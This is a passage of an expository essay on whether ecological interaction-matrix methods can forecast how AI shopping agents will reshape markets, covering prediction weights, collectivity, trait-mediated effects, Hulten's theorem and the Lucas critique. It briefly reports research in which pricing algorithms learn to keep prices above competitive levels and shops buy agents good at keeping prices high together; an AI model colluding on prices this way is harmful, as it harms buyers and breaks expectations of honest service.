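Aufderheide and colleagues scored each species in simulated webs of 50 species by the product of its influence and sensitivity, and few species scored high. Measuring the 20% of species with the highest scores gave predictions about as good as measuring 60% to 80% chosen at random. But their starting estimates were already quite good, with typical errors of 10%. A forecaster whose first estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten could easily choose the wrong species to measure.

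Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, have a method that needs no strengths at all. The formula for a net effect is a sum of terms, each combining a path between two species with the feedbacks among the species that the path leaves out. If $P$ of these terms are positive and $N$ are negative, the weight of the prediction is

$$W = \frac{|P-N|}{P+N}.$$

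The weight is 1 if all the terms have the same sign and 0 if they are evenly split. A six-to-one split gives 0.71 and a two-to-one split gives 0.33. Dambacher and colleagues tested the method on 18 model systems with five or ten variables, drawing link strengths at random from a hundredfold range. Predictions with weights above 0.5 generally had the right sign more than 90% of the time, but reliability fell rapidly at weights below 0.5.

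In the invented market, eight of the nine net effects have a weight of 1. The ninth, the agents' effect on small sellers, has a weight of 0 because one path harms them and the other helps. The forecaster therefore knows before collecting any data that only this prediction depends on measured strengths.

The method is less encouraging for large systems. Dambacher and colleagues applied it to a food web from Narragansett Bay that Yodzis had studied, and found that every weight was below 0.31 and the average was 0.10. Exact weights also become impractical to compute. A formula in a supplement to Novak and colleagues' 2011 paper gives about a million arithmetic steps for ten species and about $10^{36}$ for a hundred. A machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would take about 40 billion years, so researchers have to use approximations for systems of that size.

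Ecologists disagree about whether simplifying the system improves predictions. Dambacher and colleagues suggest merging weakly connected species with similar ones, which makes predictions more reliable but less detailed. Iles and Novak warn that merging species or ignoring weak links may make predictions worse, because it changes the mix of strong and weak links. Keeping the weak links probably helps if forecasters can estimate their strength, even roughly, from something like body size. Otherwise, each extra species mainly adds unknown numbers. An economist deciding whether to treat all small sellers as one group faces the same choice.

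### Leaks between habitats

Geography can also make outcomes more predictable. Mougi (2017), in *Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs*, simulated habitats that each had their own food web, with animals moving between them. One set of simulations had 12 habitats with 20 species each. He applied a press in one habitat and asked how often a forecaster with errors of up to a factor of ten would get the direction right.

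Predictions were most reliable when a moderate number of animals moved between habitats. Part of the disturbance then left with the animals instead of spreading along indirect paths in the habitat they left, so net effects were more likely to match direct ones. When too many animals moved, the disturbance came back and the habitats behaved like a single web.

Local markets with moderate trade between them might absorb disturbances in the same way. But Mougi disturbed only one habitat and left open what happens when a change affects every habitat, as global warming does. A shopping agent that anyone can use online could enter every local market in the same month, leaving no undisturbed market to absorb the effects.

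The kind of link matters too. Kawatsu (2024) used the mathematics of large random matrices to work out when the direction of net effects becomes unpredictable. Unpredictability was common in food webs where predators control their prey, but unlikely in large communities where species mainly compete with or help one another. Firms compete for customers and benefit from their suppliers, so an economy may be more predictable than a lake's food web. But an economy also has links in which one side gains at the other's expense, as when agents bargain down large sellers' prices, and no one yet knows the proportions of each kind.

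### What could play the part of body size in an economy

Body size helps ecologists because it is easy to measure and limits the strength of links. An animal can eat only so much, so it can't depend heavily on every kind of prey. In an economy, the closest equivalent is a budget.

Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief began compiling in the 1930s, record how much each industry buys from every other. If every industry spends half its revenue on inputs, an extra dollar of sales leads to 50 cents of orders from suppliers, 25 cents from their suppliers, and so on. Sales rise by two dollars in total, including the original dollar, and chains of five links or fewer account for 98% of that. Long chains add little here because an industry that covers its costs cannot spend more on inputs than it earns, so the argument needs no assumption about body size.

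Purchases of this kind are measured, and their effects are easier to predict because more sales lead to more orders at every step, so effects along different paths don't cancel out. Competition is mostly what makes net effects hard to predict, and a table of purchases doesn't show how many customers a shop loses when its rival cuts prices.

Detailed transaction records have a similar gap. Aufderheide and colleagues split each direct effect into two factors. If $G$ is a shop's monthly sales to AI agents and $X$ is the number of agents in the market, then

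$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial X} = \frac{G}{X} \times \frac{\partial \log G}{\partial \log X}.$$

The first factor is the shop's sales per agent, which the records contain. The second is an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the number of agents rises by 1%. Ecologists borrowed this idea from economics. Suppose 500 agents spend $1,000 a month at the shop, or $2 each. If the elasticity is 1, another agent brings in another $2 a month. If newcomers mostly shop elsewhere and the elasticity is 0.2, another agent brings in only 40 cents. That month's records would be the same in both cases, so the elasticity can't be worked out from them alone.

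Elasticities matter in food webs too. Errors in two of them, which measure how strongly a species' deaths and its feeding respond to its own numbers, did the most harm to Aufderheide and colleagues' predictions. The simulations kept the elasticities of feeding between 0.5 and 1.5, but it is only a conjecture that a similar range exists for AI agents. An agent that always chooses the cheapest offer could move all its spending to another shop over a difference of one cent, so a link with almost no sales today could become one of the strongest in the market.

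Computing costs look like a counterpart to metabolism, because an agent uses computing power whenever it searches, compares or negotiates. Firms can measure these costs from their bills, but whether the costs limit the strength of links is conjecture. One reason to doubt it is that an animal's food and metabolism are both amounts of energy, so one constrains the other, while an agent's computing bill and the money it moves have no such connection. A few cents of computing can place an order for five dollars or five million. Computing costs probably limit how many offers an agent considers more than how much it affects the seller it chooses.

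If most agents run on models from a handful of companies, the economy could have a few strong links and many weak ones. A change in one company's prices or rules could then affect a large part of the market. An analyst can count each provider's customers, but it is harder to measure how much they depend on that provider, since some could switch in an afternoon and others could not.

Even if this pattern were confirmed, it might not make forecasting easier. The calculation in which one two-step path in 400 was strong assumed that strong links were scattered at random. If they all run into or out of one provider, every two-step path through that provider is strong at both steps. Forecasters would then know where to measure, but they would also have to account for the strong indirect paths that are rare in Iles and Novak's explanation.

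A rule that works for most groups can miss the ones that matter most. Iles and Novak give the example of sea otters, whose metabolic rate is far higher than their body mass would suggest and whose effects on their communities may be among the most important. A free software package used by thousands of companies may be a similar exception. Because it has no sales, an analyst who measured the strength of links by transactions would rate its links at zero.

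## The case that totals can be forecast when their parts cannot

In the invented market, small sellers' income rises by 0.12 and large sellers' income falls by 0.6, so together they lose 0.48. A forecaster who can't tell whether small sellers will gain or lose can still be confident that the total falls. Let $c$ be the strength with which large sellers take income from small ones, which was 0.7 in the original version. The change in combined income is

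$$-0.3 - 0.6 + 0.6c = -0.3 - 0.6(1-c),$$

which is negative whenever $c$ is below 1. If $c$ were above 1, small sellers would pick up more than a dollar for every dollar that large sellers lose. That could happen if income means profit and small shops have fatter margins, but it is unlikely if income means sales. The total rose in some of the earlier random draws only because they let $c$ go as high as 2.2. If the forecaster can rule out values above 1, the total falls in every draw.

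The total is no more precise than its parts here. Cutting $c$ from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers both the total and small sellers' income by 0.18, but a change of that size can't reverse a loss of 0.48.

### When errors cancel in a sum

In other cases, errors in the parts cancel in the total. When two close rivals harmed each other with strength 0.95 instead of 0.9, each one's response to a press nearly doubled, but their combined income rose by almost the same amount, 0.51 instead of 0.53.

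A short calculation explains why. Suppose that every group limits itself with strength 1 and that each unit of income a group gains costs all the other groups a combined amount $s$. Let $P$ be the sum of all the presses and $T$ the change in total income. Adding up the steady-state equations of all the groups gives

$$T = \frac{P}{1+s}.$$

The total doesn't depend on how the harm each group causes is divided among the others. A forecaster needs only each group's combined harm, which is easier to estimate than any single link because differences between links partly average out. In an economy of 50 groups whose link strengths vary independently by half their average, the combined harm varies by only about 7% from group to group. Averaging helps much less if the strengths vary together, as they might when many agents run on the same model.

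Ecologists have found that averages are also easier to recover from data. Barbier, Bunin and Leibold (2025), in *Getting more by asking for less*, simulated competing species across many sites and tried to infer the links between species from where they lived. They could rarely infer individual links accurately, but could estimate the links' mean and variance much more reliably.

The cancellation works only if every group counts equally in the total. Suppose the first rival pays tax at 20% and the second at 25%. Their combined income rises whether they harm each other with strength 0.9 or 0.95, but tax revenue falls by 0.13 in the first case and by 0.38 in the second. A finance ministry could therefore forecast sellers' combined income well and still make a poor forecast of the tax on it.

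Rare species may disrupt forecasts of totals less than forecasts of single species. In *Correlations at criticality in ecological communities*, Goldberg and Shnerb (2026) studied models of competing species and found that the patterns of change a community barely resists tend to concentrate on its rare species, so they add little to the community's total fluctuations. The models covered random environmental changes rather than presses, but the same reasoning suggests that many tiny shops on the edge of closing could be individually unpredictable without much effect on total retail income.

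### Sorting links into strong, medium and weak

Some properties of a whole system don't depend on the inverse matrix. Barabás and Allesina examined two, stability and reactivity. A system is reactive if a small disturbance can grow at first, even when it later dies away.

They assumed that an ecologist knows which links are absent and how strong the strongest positive and negative links are. The ecologist then sorts every other link into a rough class. The best practical scheme had strong, medium and weak classes for positive links and the same for negative links, with each class four times as strong as the next. For example, if the strongest link has a strength of 16, the classes are 16, 4 and 1.

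Barabás and Allesina tested this on random communities of 50 to 500 species, after deliberately putting 10% of the links in a neighbouring class. Stability is hardest to predict when the leading eigenvalue, the one with the largest real part, is close to zero. Predictions from the rough classes were correct 90% of the time when its distance from zero was within 5% of the total spread of the eigenvalues, and 97% of the time when it was within 10%. Estimates of reactivity were less precise, but more than 90% fell within 23% of the corresponding spread. In 10,000 simulated food webs based on body size, the errors were about half as large.

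Random matrix theory helps explain why such crude information is enough. If the entries of a large matrix for $S$ species are independent, with mean zero and variance $V$, the eigenvalues fill a circle of radius $\sqrt{SV}$. The radius depends on the entries' variance, not their exact values. If the entries are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, rounding each one to $-1$, 0 or 1 increases the radius by 22%. Allowing $-0.5$ and $0.5$ as well reduces the error to 6%.

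The rounding tends to exaggerate the variance, so the method is more likely to predict instability where there is none than to miss real instability. It overestimated the leading eigenvalue in all nine real food webs that Barabás and Allesina examined. However, those webs can't show how well the method tells stable webs from unstable ones, because the data left out each species' effect on itself and every web came out unstable.

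The method also fails when a few links are far stronger than the rest, because it rounds almost all the others to zero. For such systems, Barabás and Allesina recommend studying only the strong links, as in the previous section. Where many links matter, they found that rough knowledge of many of them helps a lot, much more than very accurate measurements of a couple.

This is good evidence that a forecaster could tell whether a market will settle down after agents arrive, but weaker evidence that they could forecast totals. The first forecast avoids the inverse, which turns small errors in near-zero eigenvalues into large ones. The response of total income to a press still depends on the inverse, so forecasting it requires the kind of cancellation described above. Whether every group survives also depends on the inverse, so a forecaster can't establish that from rough classes.

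### A test for long chains of effects

A forecaster may also want to know how far effects travel. Zelnik and colleagues propose the spectral radius $\phi$ of the scaled interaction matrix as a measure of this and call it collectivity. When $\phi$ is below 1, the combined effect of all paths of $n$ steps eventually shrinks like $\phi^n$. Paths longer than about

$$\frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log \phi}$$

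steps therefore contribute less than a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 1%, this interaction horizon is about 7 steps when $\phi = 0.5$ and 44 steps when $\phi = 0.9$.

They tested the measure on 5,000 simulated communities, each drawn from a pool of 50 species, and used no field data. As $\phi$ rose, removing one species had larger effects on species it had no direct link with. Early responses to a lasting change also predicted later ones less well. Once $\phi$ was close to 1 or higher, the level a species would reach alone no longer explained its level in the community. In a market like that, knowing how well a shop would do without competitors would be little help in predicting how well it would do with them.

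Estimating $\phi$ doesn't require measuring every link. If the links have no particular structure, a rough estimate is

$$\phi \approx \sqrt{q(S-1)\,m^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of groups, $q$ is the connectance and $m$ is the typical strength of a link, relative to how strongly groups limit themselves. An economy of 100 groups with a connectance of 0.1 and a typical strength of 0.2 would have a $\phi$ of about 0.63 and a horizon of about 10 steps. Structure can change this a great deal. The highest value consistent with the same figures is about 6.3, while a strict hierarchy, in which effects flow only one way, can bring $\phi$ down to zero.

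The invented market is such a hierarchy, so its $\phi$ is zero. The two-step path through large sellers still turns small sellers' loss into a gain, even though a $\phi$ of zero suggests that indirect effects are negligible. The spectral radius indicates how quickly effects fade along long paths, so a low value doesn't mean that a forecaster can ignore short ones. A high value is more useful, as a warning. When the value is high, Zelnik and colleagues recommend that ecologists stop tracing individual paths and study properties of the whole community.

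### Small models of large communities

Ecologists often describe two or three species with a small model, although those species live among hundreds of others. Marcus and Bunin (2024), in *When can few-species models describe dynamics within a complex community?*, tested when such models work. They took groups of three to five species whose numbers would rise and fall forever in isolation and placed them in large simulated communities. Each species interacted with only a few others, mostly through competition.

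Parameters from the isolated group usually gave the wrong behaviour. A small model could still work if its parameters absorbed the influence of the neighbours. In the simplest case, the surrounding species affect the group but the group doesn't affect them. Each species in the group then has an effective carrying capacity

$$K_i^{\text{eff}} = K_i - \sum_k \alpha_{ik} N_k,$$

where $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone, $N_k$ is the level of neighbour $k$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the harm that this neighbour does to it. In one of their examples, a neighbour at level 1 with a strength of 0.5 halves a carrying capacity of 1. With this adjustment, the small model is exact for very large communities.

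When effects run both ways, the model also needs adjusted growth rates and link strengths, and is only approximate. Its average error stayed below 0.1 when links were fairly weak, compared with about 0.5 for two unrelated communities. Adding the group's neighbours to the model made it more accurate. No small model worked when a substantial share of the whole community kept fluctuating.

A small model of one market could work the same way if an analyst fitted it to data from the real economy. But $K_i^{\text{eff}}$ depends on the levels of the neighbouring markets. If agents enter those markets too, the levels change and the fitted parameters are out of date.

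Experiments with microbes give more direct support for forecasting whole-system outcomes. Moran and Tikhonov (2024), in *Emergent predictability in microbial ecosystems*, reanalysed two sets of experiments on communities assembled from a fixed library of strains. They sorted the strains into a few groups, used only the total abundance of each group to predict properties of the community, and tested the predictions on held-out data. For four of the five properties, these simple models predicted communities with many strains better than communities with few. For production of butyrate, a fatty acid made by gut bacteria, a simple model explained 85% of the variation among communities with the most strains, while the best model of similar complexity explained 49% among those with the fewest.

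Two standard ecological models did not reproduce this pattern, so it isn't clear why it occurs or whether economies would share it. The predictions also used the composition of each community after it had formed. Someone forecasting the effects of agents on an economy has to predict the economy's composition first.

### What an industry's sales reveal about total output

Economists have a theorem about totals that needs no map of the links. Charles Hulten proved it in 1978, and Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, express it as

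$$d\log Y = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d\log A_i.$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $A_i$ is the productivity of industry $i$ (how much it makes from given inputs), and $\lambda_i$ is the industry's sales divided by GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity rises by 1%, total output rises by about 0.04%.

This is because the economy saves 1% of what it was spending on that industry's products. Buyers and sellers will also rearrange their purchases, but in an efficient economy small rearrangements bring almost no further gain, because everyone was already making the best use of resources. $\lambda_i$ includes sales to other firms, so it already accounts for the benefit to industries further along the supply chain.

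The theorem is a straight-line approximation, and Baqaee and Farhi show that it can fail badly for large shocks. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so they are equally important under the theorem. But losing most of the electricity supply would do far more damage than losing most of Walmart, because factories can't run without power, whereas shoppers can go to other stores.

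Baqaee and Farhi put the shock to oil production in the 1970s oil crisis at 13%. Crude oil was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so the theorem implies a fall in world output of $0.018 \times 13\% = 0.23\%$. But buyers couldn't easily do without oil, so its price soared, and by 1979 its share had reached 7.6%. Averaging the two shares gives a weight of 4.7% and a fall of 0.61%, almost three times as large. This correction is easy to make afterwards, but to make it in advance, a forecaster has to know how easily buyers can replace oil and how easily workers and materials can move between industries, which the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

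The theorem also assumes that the economy has had time to adjust. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) considers a 5% shock to the $500 billion market for integrated circuits. In the long run, the shock costs about $25 billion, as the theorem predicts. In the short run, manufacturers can't find other suppliers, so they stop making 5% of the roughly $5 trillion of goods that contain chips, a loss of about $250 billion.

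Economists have used the theorem to forecast AI's effect on total output, with very different results. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each, and gets a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same kind of formula but assumes that AI affects 19.9% of tasks and raises productivity in them by 175.1%, and that labour makes up 57% of costs. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of about 20%, some 30 times Acemoglu's.

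Much of the gap comes from the inputs. According to *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Acemoglu's 27% figure for the gain per task came from 2023 studies of call-centre work and writing, when AI systems were far weaker. But a gain of 175% is also too large for a straight-line formula. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each task by 64%. Using 64% instead of 175% lowers the total from 20% to about 7%. For a productivity gain of 1%, the gain and the cost reduction would be almost equal, so using one or the other would barely change the total.

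The theorem also requires an efficient economy, which makes it harder to apply to markets full of buying agents. Much of what these agents do is move customers from one seller to another. If some sellers can charge well above their costs, this can change total output even when nobody's productivity has changed.

### Who loses when the total rises

The obvious objection to forecasting totals is that they don't show who loses. Each seller depends on their own income, so an accurate forecast of all sellers' combined income is little help to a shopkeeper who is about to close.

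Defenders of totals can reply that a total can be defined to take losers into account. In *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents*, Baqaee and Burstein (2026) measure the gain from a change as the resources the economy would have left over after making every household at least as well off as before. The measure is negative if compensating everyone would take more resources than the economy has. They show that Hulten's theorem carries over to this measure, and in *Aggregate Welfare with Discrete Choice Across Places and Jobs* (2026) they extend it to people who respond by moving or changing jobs.

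The measure shows that compensation is possible, but someone still has to pay it. Paying it may not require a forecast for every group. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down but not which ones, and it pays the owners after the fire. A government could similarly set money aside and pay sellers after their losses appeared, if it could tell which losses the agents had caused.

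The insurer forecasts the sum of the losses, but the totals in this section subtract losses from gains. In the invented market, large sellers lose 0.6 and small sellers gain 0.12, for a net loss of 0.48. A fund of 0.48 would cover the large sellers' loss only if the government also took the small sellers' gain. The two close rivals are a harder case because the forecaster can predict their combined income almost exactly and still not know, to within a factor of two, how much compensation the second rival would need.

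## The case that AI agents change the links themselves

A forecaster relies on links that someone measured earlier, whether she follows every group, only the strongest links or just a total. Tailwind CSS, a free web-design toolkit, shows how that can fail. As long as programmers installed the software themselves, more downloads meant more paying customers. An analyst who measured that link in 2022 and then watched downloads climb would have predicted higher revenue, but revenue collapsed. If Koren and colleagues are right about the cause, coding agents changed the link between Tailwind's downloads and its revenue.

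On this view, a fixed interaction matrix is the wrong tool, however accurate, because newcomers change how the existing groups deal with one another. When a third species changes the strength of the link between two others, ecologists call it an interaction modification. They call the effect trait-mediated if the third species changes how animals behave or grow rather than how many there are.

### Snails that smell a crab

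*Susceptibility to Predation Affects Trait-Mediated Indirect Interactions by Reversing Interspecific Competition* (Mowles, Rundle and Cotton, 2011) reports an experiment on two sea snails that graze on the same seaweed. The common periwinkle has a tall shell that leaves it vulnerable to crabs, while the flat topshell's flatter shell protects it better. The researchers put hungry snails in dishes of seawater with a disc of sea lettuce. Some dishes also received water from a tank where a crab had been eating snails. No crab entered the dishes, so the number of snails stayed the same.

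Over 24 hours, the crab scent cut a lone periwinkle's food intake by more than 54%, while topshells hardly responded. When the researchers put one snail of each species in the same dish of plain seawater, the periwinkle usually drove the topshell off the food. With crab scent in the water, the periwinkle retreated and the topshell fed. An ecologist who had measured the competition only in plain seawater would have predicted the wrong winner. The paired trials lasted only about three hours, and Mowles and colleagues mixed the scent to provoke the strongest possible response, so their result is better evidence that such reversals can happen than that they are common.

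Fear of predators can also affect species further along a food chain. *Restricting Prey Dispersal Can Overestimate the Importance of Predation in Trophic Cascades* describes a meadow experiment in which spiders that could not eat grasshoppers, because their mouthparts did not work, helped the grass about as much as spiders that could. In *Scared to Death?*, Preisser, Bolnick and Benard (2005) pooled many experiments and found that intimidation alone had 63% of predators' total effect on their prey, and eating alone had 51%. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because the two effects overlap. Intimidation's share rose to 85% for effects on the prey's own food.

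A later analysis, *Consumptive effects are stronger but more variable than non-consumptive effects*, reversed the first ranking and found that predators harm prey more by eating them than by frightening them. It compared only the effects on prey, so it doesn't show how much the prey's fear affects the plants they eat, which is the indirect effect.

A changed link doesn't always change the outcome. According to *Ecosystem engineering strengthens bottom-up and weakens top-down effects via trait-mediated indirect interactions*, sheep grazing changed grasshoppers' behavior in ways that made each spider in small enclosures less successful at catching them. Spiders in the larger pasture did no worse, apparently because there were more grasshoppers to catch.

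### When a matrix can represent a changed link

Defenders of the matrix can partly answer this objection. If topshells eat more when there are more crabs, while the number of periwinkles stays the same, an ecologist can enter that gain as a direct effect of crabs on topshells. The matrix then gives the right answer for a small change in the number of crabs, even though the crabs help topshells by scaring their competitors, the periwinkles.

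For larger changes this stops working, as the invented market shows. Small sellers gain 0.7 for every unit of income that large sellers lose, perhaps because shoppers who leave a large shop tend to try a small one nearby. Agents might send some of that spending to manufacturers abroad instead. Suppose that each unit of agent trade weakens the link by 0.25. The equation for small sellers becomes

$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = -0.3\,x_1 - (0.7 - 0.25\,x_1)\,x_3 - x_2.$$

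Under a press of $p$, agent trade still rises by $p$ and large sellers' income still falls by $0.6p$. Small sellers end up with

$$x_2 = -0.3p + 0.6p\,(0.7 - 0.25p) = 0.12p - 0.15p^2.$$

| Press $p$ | Strength of the link | Small sellers, fixed matrix | Small sellers, changing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.675 | +0.012 | +0.0105 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | +0.048 | +0.024 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | +0.096 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | +0.12 | −0.03 |

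The fixed matrix is nearly right when there are few agents. Small sellers' gain peaks at a press of 0.4, disappears at 0.8 and then turns into a loss. By that point the link has weakened by less than a third and kept its sign. The forecaster got the direction wrong earlier because she knew the strengths of the links only roughly. Here she gets it wrong despite measuring every link perfectly, because she measured them before the agents arrived.

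She could try to measure the modifications too, but there are far more of them than links. An economy of 10 groups has 90 possible links from one group to another, and any of the other eight groups could modify each link, which makes 720 possible modifications. With 100 groups, there are 970,200. *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity* (Terry, Tabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ecologists expect such modifications to be widespread but have measured them in only a few large communities.

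Estimating even the ordinary links takes time. Terry and colleagues note that methods that assume no particular model of the community often need a time series of more than 35 to 40 observations, even for simplified communities. With monthly sales figures, collecting that many takes about three years, and the agents could change the links during that time.

### New groups and new links

Agents also resemble an invading species, because a matrix made before they arrived has no row or column for them. Adding one group to an economy of ten raises the number of entries from 100 to 121, and the forecaster has no past data for the 21 new ones. Agents may also connect groups that didn't affect each other before. For example, two florists in distant towns don't compete until an agent compares their prices and delivery times.

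In an undergraduate thesis, *The Predictability of Qualitative Food Web Dynamics*, Rockow (2021) tested whether an invasion makes a community harder to predict. He simulated a web of ten species with 14 feeding links, then removed species one at a time and, in separate runs, added a plant, a mid-level consumer or a top predator. For each new web, he calculated how often an error in a single link would reverse the predicted direction of a species' response to a press.

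Removing a species generally made the rest easier to predict, as he had expected. When the errors were large, the share of wrong predictions fell by about four percentage points for each extra link the removed species had held. To his surprise, adding a species generally made prediction easier too.

Rockow suspects that his method produced the second result. The calculation applies only to stable webs, so it leaves out errors large enough to make a web unstable. If the extra species brought the web closer to instability, the software would have tested it against smaller errors, making it look more predictable than it was. He concludes that the thesis offers little insight into invasions until someone checks this.

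Three additions to one web are too few to settle the question. The test was also easier than the real problem, because it assumed a complete map of the web that already included the invader. Someone forecasting before the agents arrive doesn't know which links they will form.

### Behaviour measured under old rules

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. Early models of whole economies recorded how quantities such as prices and employment moved together. The critique, as *Economic World Model* (2026) summarises it, is that people's responses to a policy can change those relationships.

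For example, suppose a shop's sales records show that customers buy 20% more in any week when prices are 10% lower. The owner makes the discount permanent, and most of the extra sales disappear. The records were accurate, but they came from weeks when customers expected the sale to end and stocked up before prices rose again.

Economists responded by building models from the decisions of individual households and firms, hoping that people's preferences change less than their habits. A shopper who hands her shopping to an AI agent may well want the same things as before, but the agent now makes the choice, and its model and instructions affect what it buys. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town of 100 AI agents and found that swapping the underlying model changed every outcome they measured.

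People may behave differently too. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) observes that researchers have a limited understanding of how human decisions change around AI, and of whether and how AI agents adapt to people and to each other. In its example, scientists who know that an AI may referee their papers might write them differently or even choose other projects.

Simulation might help make up for the lack of data. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, points out that estimates from past data depend on the institutions and technology of their time. It proposes simulating people in hypothetical futures instead. *Economic World Model* trains software to imitate the recorded decisions of real households. This approach answers Lucas's objection only if the software can also predict how households would respond to rules they have never lived under, and records of past decisions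 are weak evidence of those responses.

A published forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose small sellers would gain 0.12 if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster announces a gain of $f$, and landlords respond by raising rents by half of that amount. The actual gain is then $0.12 - 0.5f$, so if she announces 0.12, sellers gain only 0.06. A forecaster who knows how her readers will respond can allow for it. Here she would announce 0.08, and the actual gain would be 0.08.

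Sudden responses can make a correct public forecast impossible. Suppose instead that large sellers start a price war whenever the announced gain is 0.05 or more, and that the war reduces small sellers' gain by 0.2. Any announcement of 0.05 or more then leads to a loss of 0.08, and any lower announcement leads to a gain of 0.12. Every public forecast is therefore wrong, but a secret forecast of 0.12 would be correct.

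The influence can also make forecasts more accurate. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may adjust their behaviour to fit an AI system's expectations of them, which psychologists call behavioural confirmation. If an agent predicts that its user will want the same coffee every month and offers her nothing else, the prediction will usually be right because the agent has limited her choices.

### Agents change markets, and markets change agents

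Hadfield and Koh describe two opposing effects on competition. Agents can search with less effort than people, which may make sellers compete more closely, but pricing software may make them compete less. In experiments, independent algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. A forecaster therefore can't assume either that agents will strengthen the link between two rival shops or that they will weaken it.

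Competition among the makers of agents affects which agents people use. The value of an agent to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. If one type works best with others of the same type, each sale makes it more attractive to the next buyer. Another type might exploit the first, and so become more valuable as the first spreads. Competing shops could buy agents from the same company because those agents are good at keeping prices high together.

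Bargaining creates a similar incentive. A person may get a better deal by using an agent that is less eager to settle, and designing one is easier than finding a human negotiator with the right temperament. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone uses such agents, a race to the bottom could destroy some of the gains from trade. The agents in a row labelled "shopping agents" would then keep changing their behaviour in response to the market.

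The other rows may not last either. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which lower costs of running different businesses together cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries. An analyst who had measured the links between separate industries would then have the wrong list of groups. Much of this is theory, and Hadfield and Koh present it as open questions, so it is better evidence that the links could change than that they already have.

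How much agents can change the links between people depends partly on how open the agent economy is to the human one. Agents sealed off from the human economy could not change the link between two human shopkeepers. But Tomašev and colleagues think a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents need to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. In the invented market, if a limit kept agent trade below 0.8, the fixed matrix would still correctly predict whether small sellers' income rises or falls. Setting such a limit is harder than calculating it because, as they point out, permeability results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it, so changing it requires coordination.

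### How fast the links would change

If links change slowly enough, a forecast based on the old ones can still be useful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

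Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that many links would keep roughly their old strength for some time, though they don't discuss interaction matrices. In the invented market, the forecast that small sellers gain stays correct until the link falls from 0.7 to 0.5. That takes four years if the link weakens by 0.05 a year, or four months if it weakens by 0.05 a month.

Slow change can still have unpredictable outcomes. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and both transformed economies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing organisations and rules as fixed. They see institutions as a source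 of stability but want serious reforms, and in medicine they ask how drug testing could become faster. Such reforms would change links that had been stable.

Their argument seems strongest for links that run through contracts, regulators and large organisations, and weaker for links that depend on individual habits. By Black Friday 2026, far more people were taking shopping advice from AI than were letting it place the order. Tailwind's readers disappeared without any law or organisation having to change first.

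Terry and colleagues recommend that ecologists keep using interaction matrices but treat them as "uncertain, transient abstractions" and state clearly the conditions to which each one applies. They note that the ecologist Robert MacArthur thought linear matrices might be "hopelessly far from the truth". Even so, 35 of the 210 articles published in *Ecology Letters* in 2023 used interaction matrices. Terry and colleagues think the matrices are often more useful for predicting patterns across a whole community than for forecasting a single species.

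Following this advice in a market would mean measuring each link, recording how much trade agents handle at the time, and measuring again as that amount grows. In the invented market, an analyst who did this at a press of 0.4 would find that the link had weakened from 0.7 to 0.6. If she assumed it would keep weakening at the same rate, she would expect it to reach 0.5 at a press of 0.8, and could warn small sellers of the reversal while their income was still above its old level.

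## How forecasts of ecological interventions have turned out

An analyst who wanted to measure the links again as agents arrive would have to infer them from records of how sales and incomes change. Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues tried the equivalent with very simple ecosystems in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024). They used records from 110 microcosms, small laboratory cultures that each held three to five species of single-celled aquatic organisms. Another team had kept the cultures under constant conditions for 19 days and estimated the population of each species daily from video.

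Botelho and colleagues fitted the standard Lotka-Volterra model, in which each species' growth rate per head depends on the numbers of all the species present:

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\frac{dn_i}{dt} = r_i + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,n_j + p_i.$$

Here $n_i$ is the abundance of species $i$, $r_i$ is its growth rate when every species is rare, $a_{ij}$ is the effect of each individual of species $j$ on species $i$, and $p_i$ is a press, which is zero until someone intervenes. A culture of $S$ species has $S$ growth rates, $S^2$ link strengths $a_{ij}$ and $S$ starting levels to estimate, for a total of 15 numbers with three species and 35 with five.

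Models with very different sets of numbers fitted the same records about equally well, so the researchers kept 500 well-fitting models for each microcosm. They ran each model for three more days, with and without pressing one species downwards, and noted whether the press left each species higher or lower. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 425 of the 500 models (85%) gave the same direction.

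By that standard, 91% of the simulated presses had ambiguous results. In a typical five-species culture, the models gave a consistent direction of change for almost no species other than the one pressed. From the records, the models could clearly identify fewer than 1% of the relationships between species as competition, mutual help or predation.

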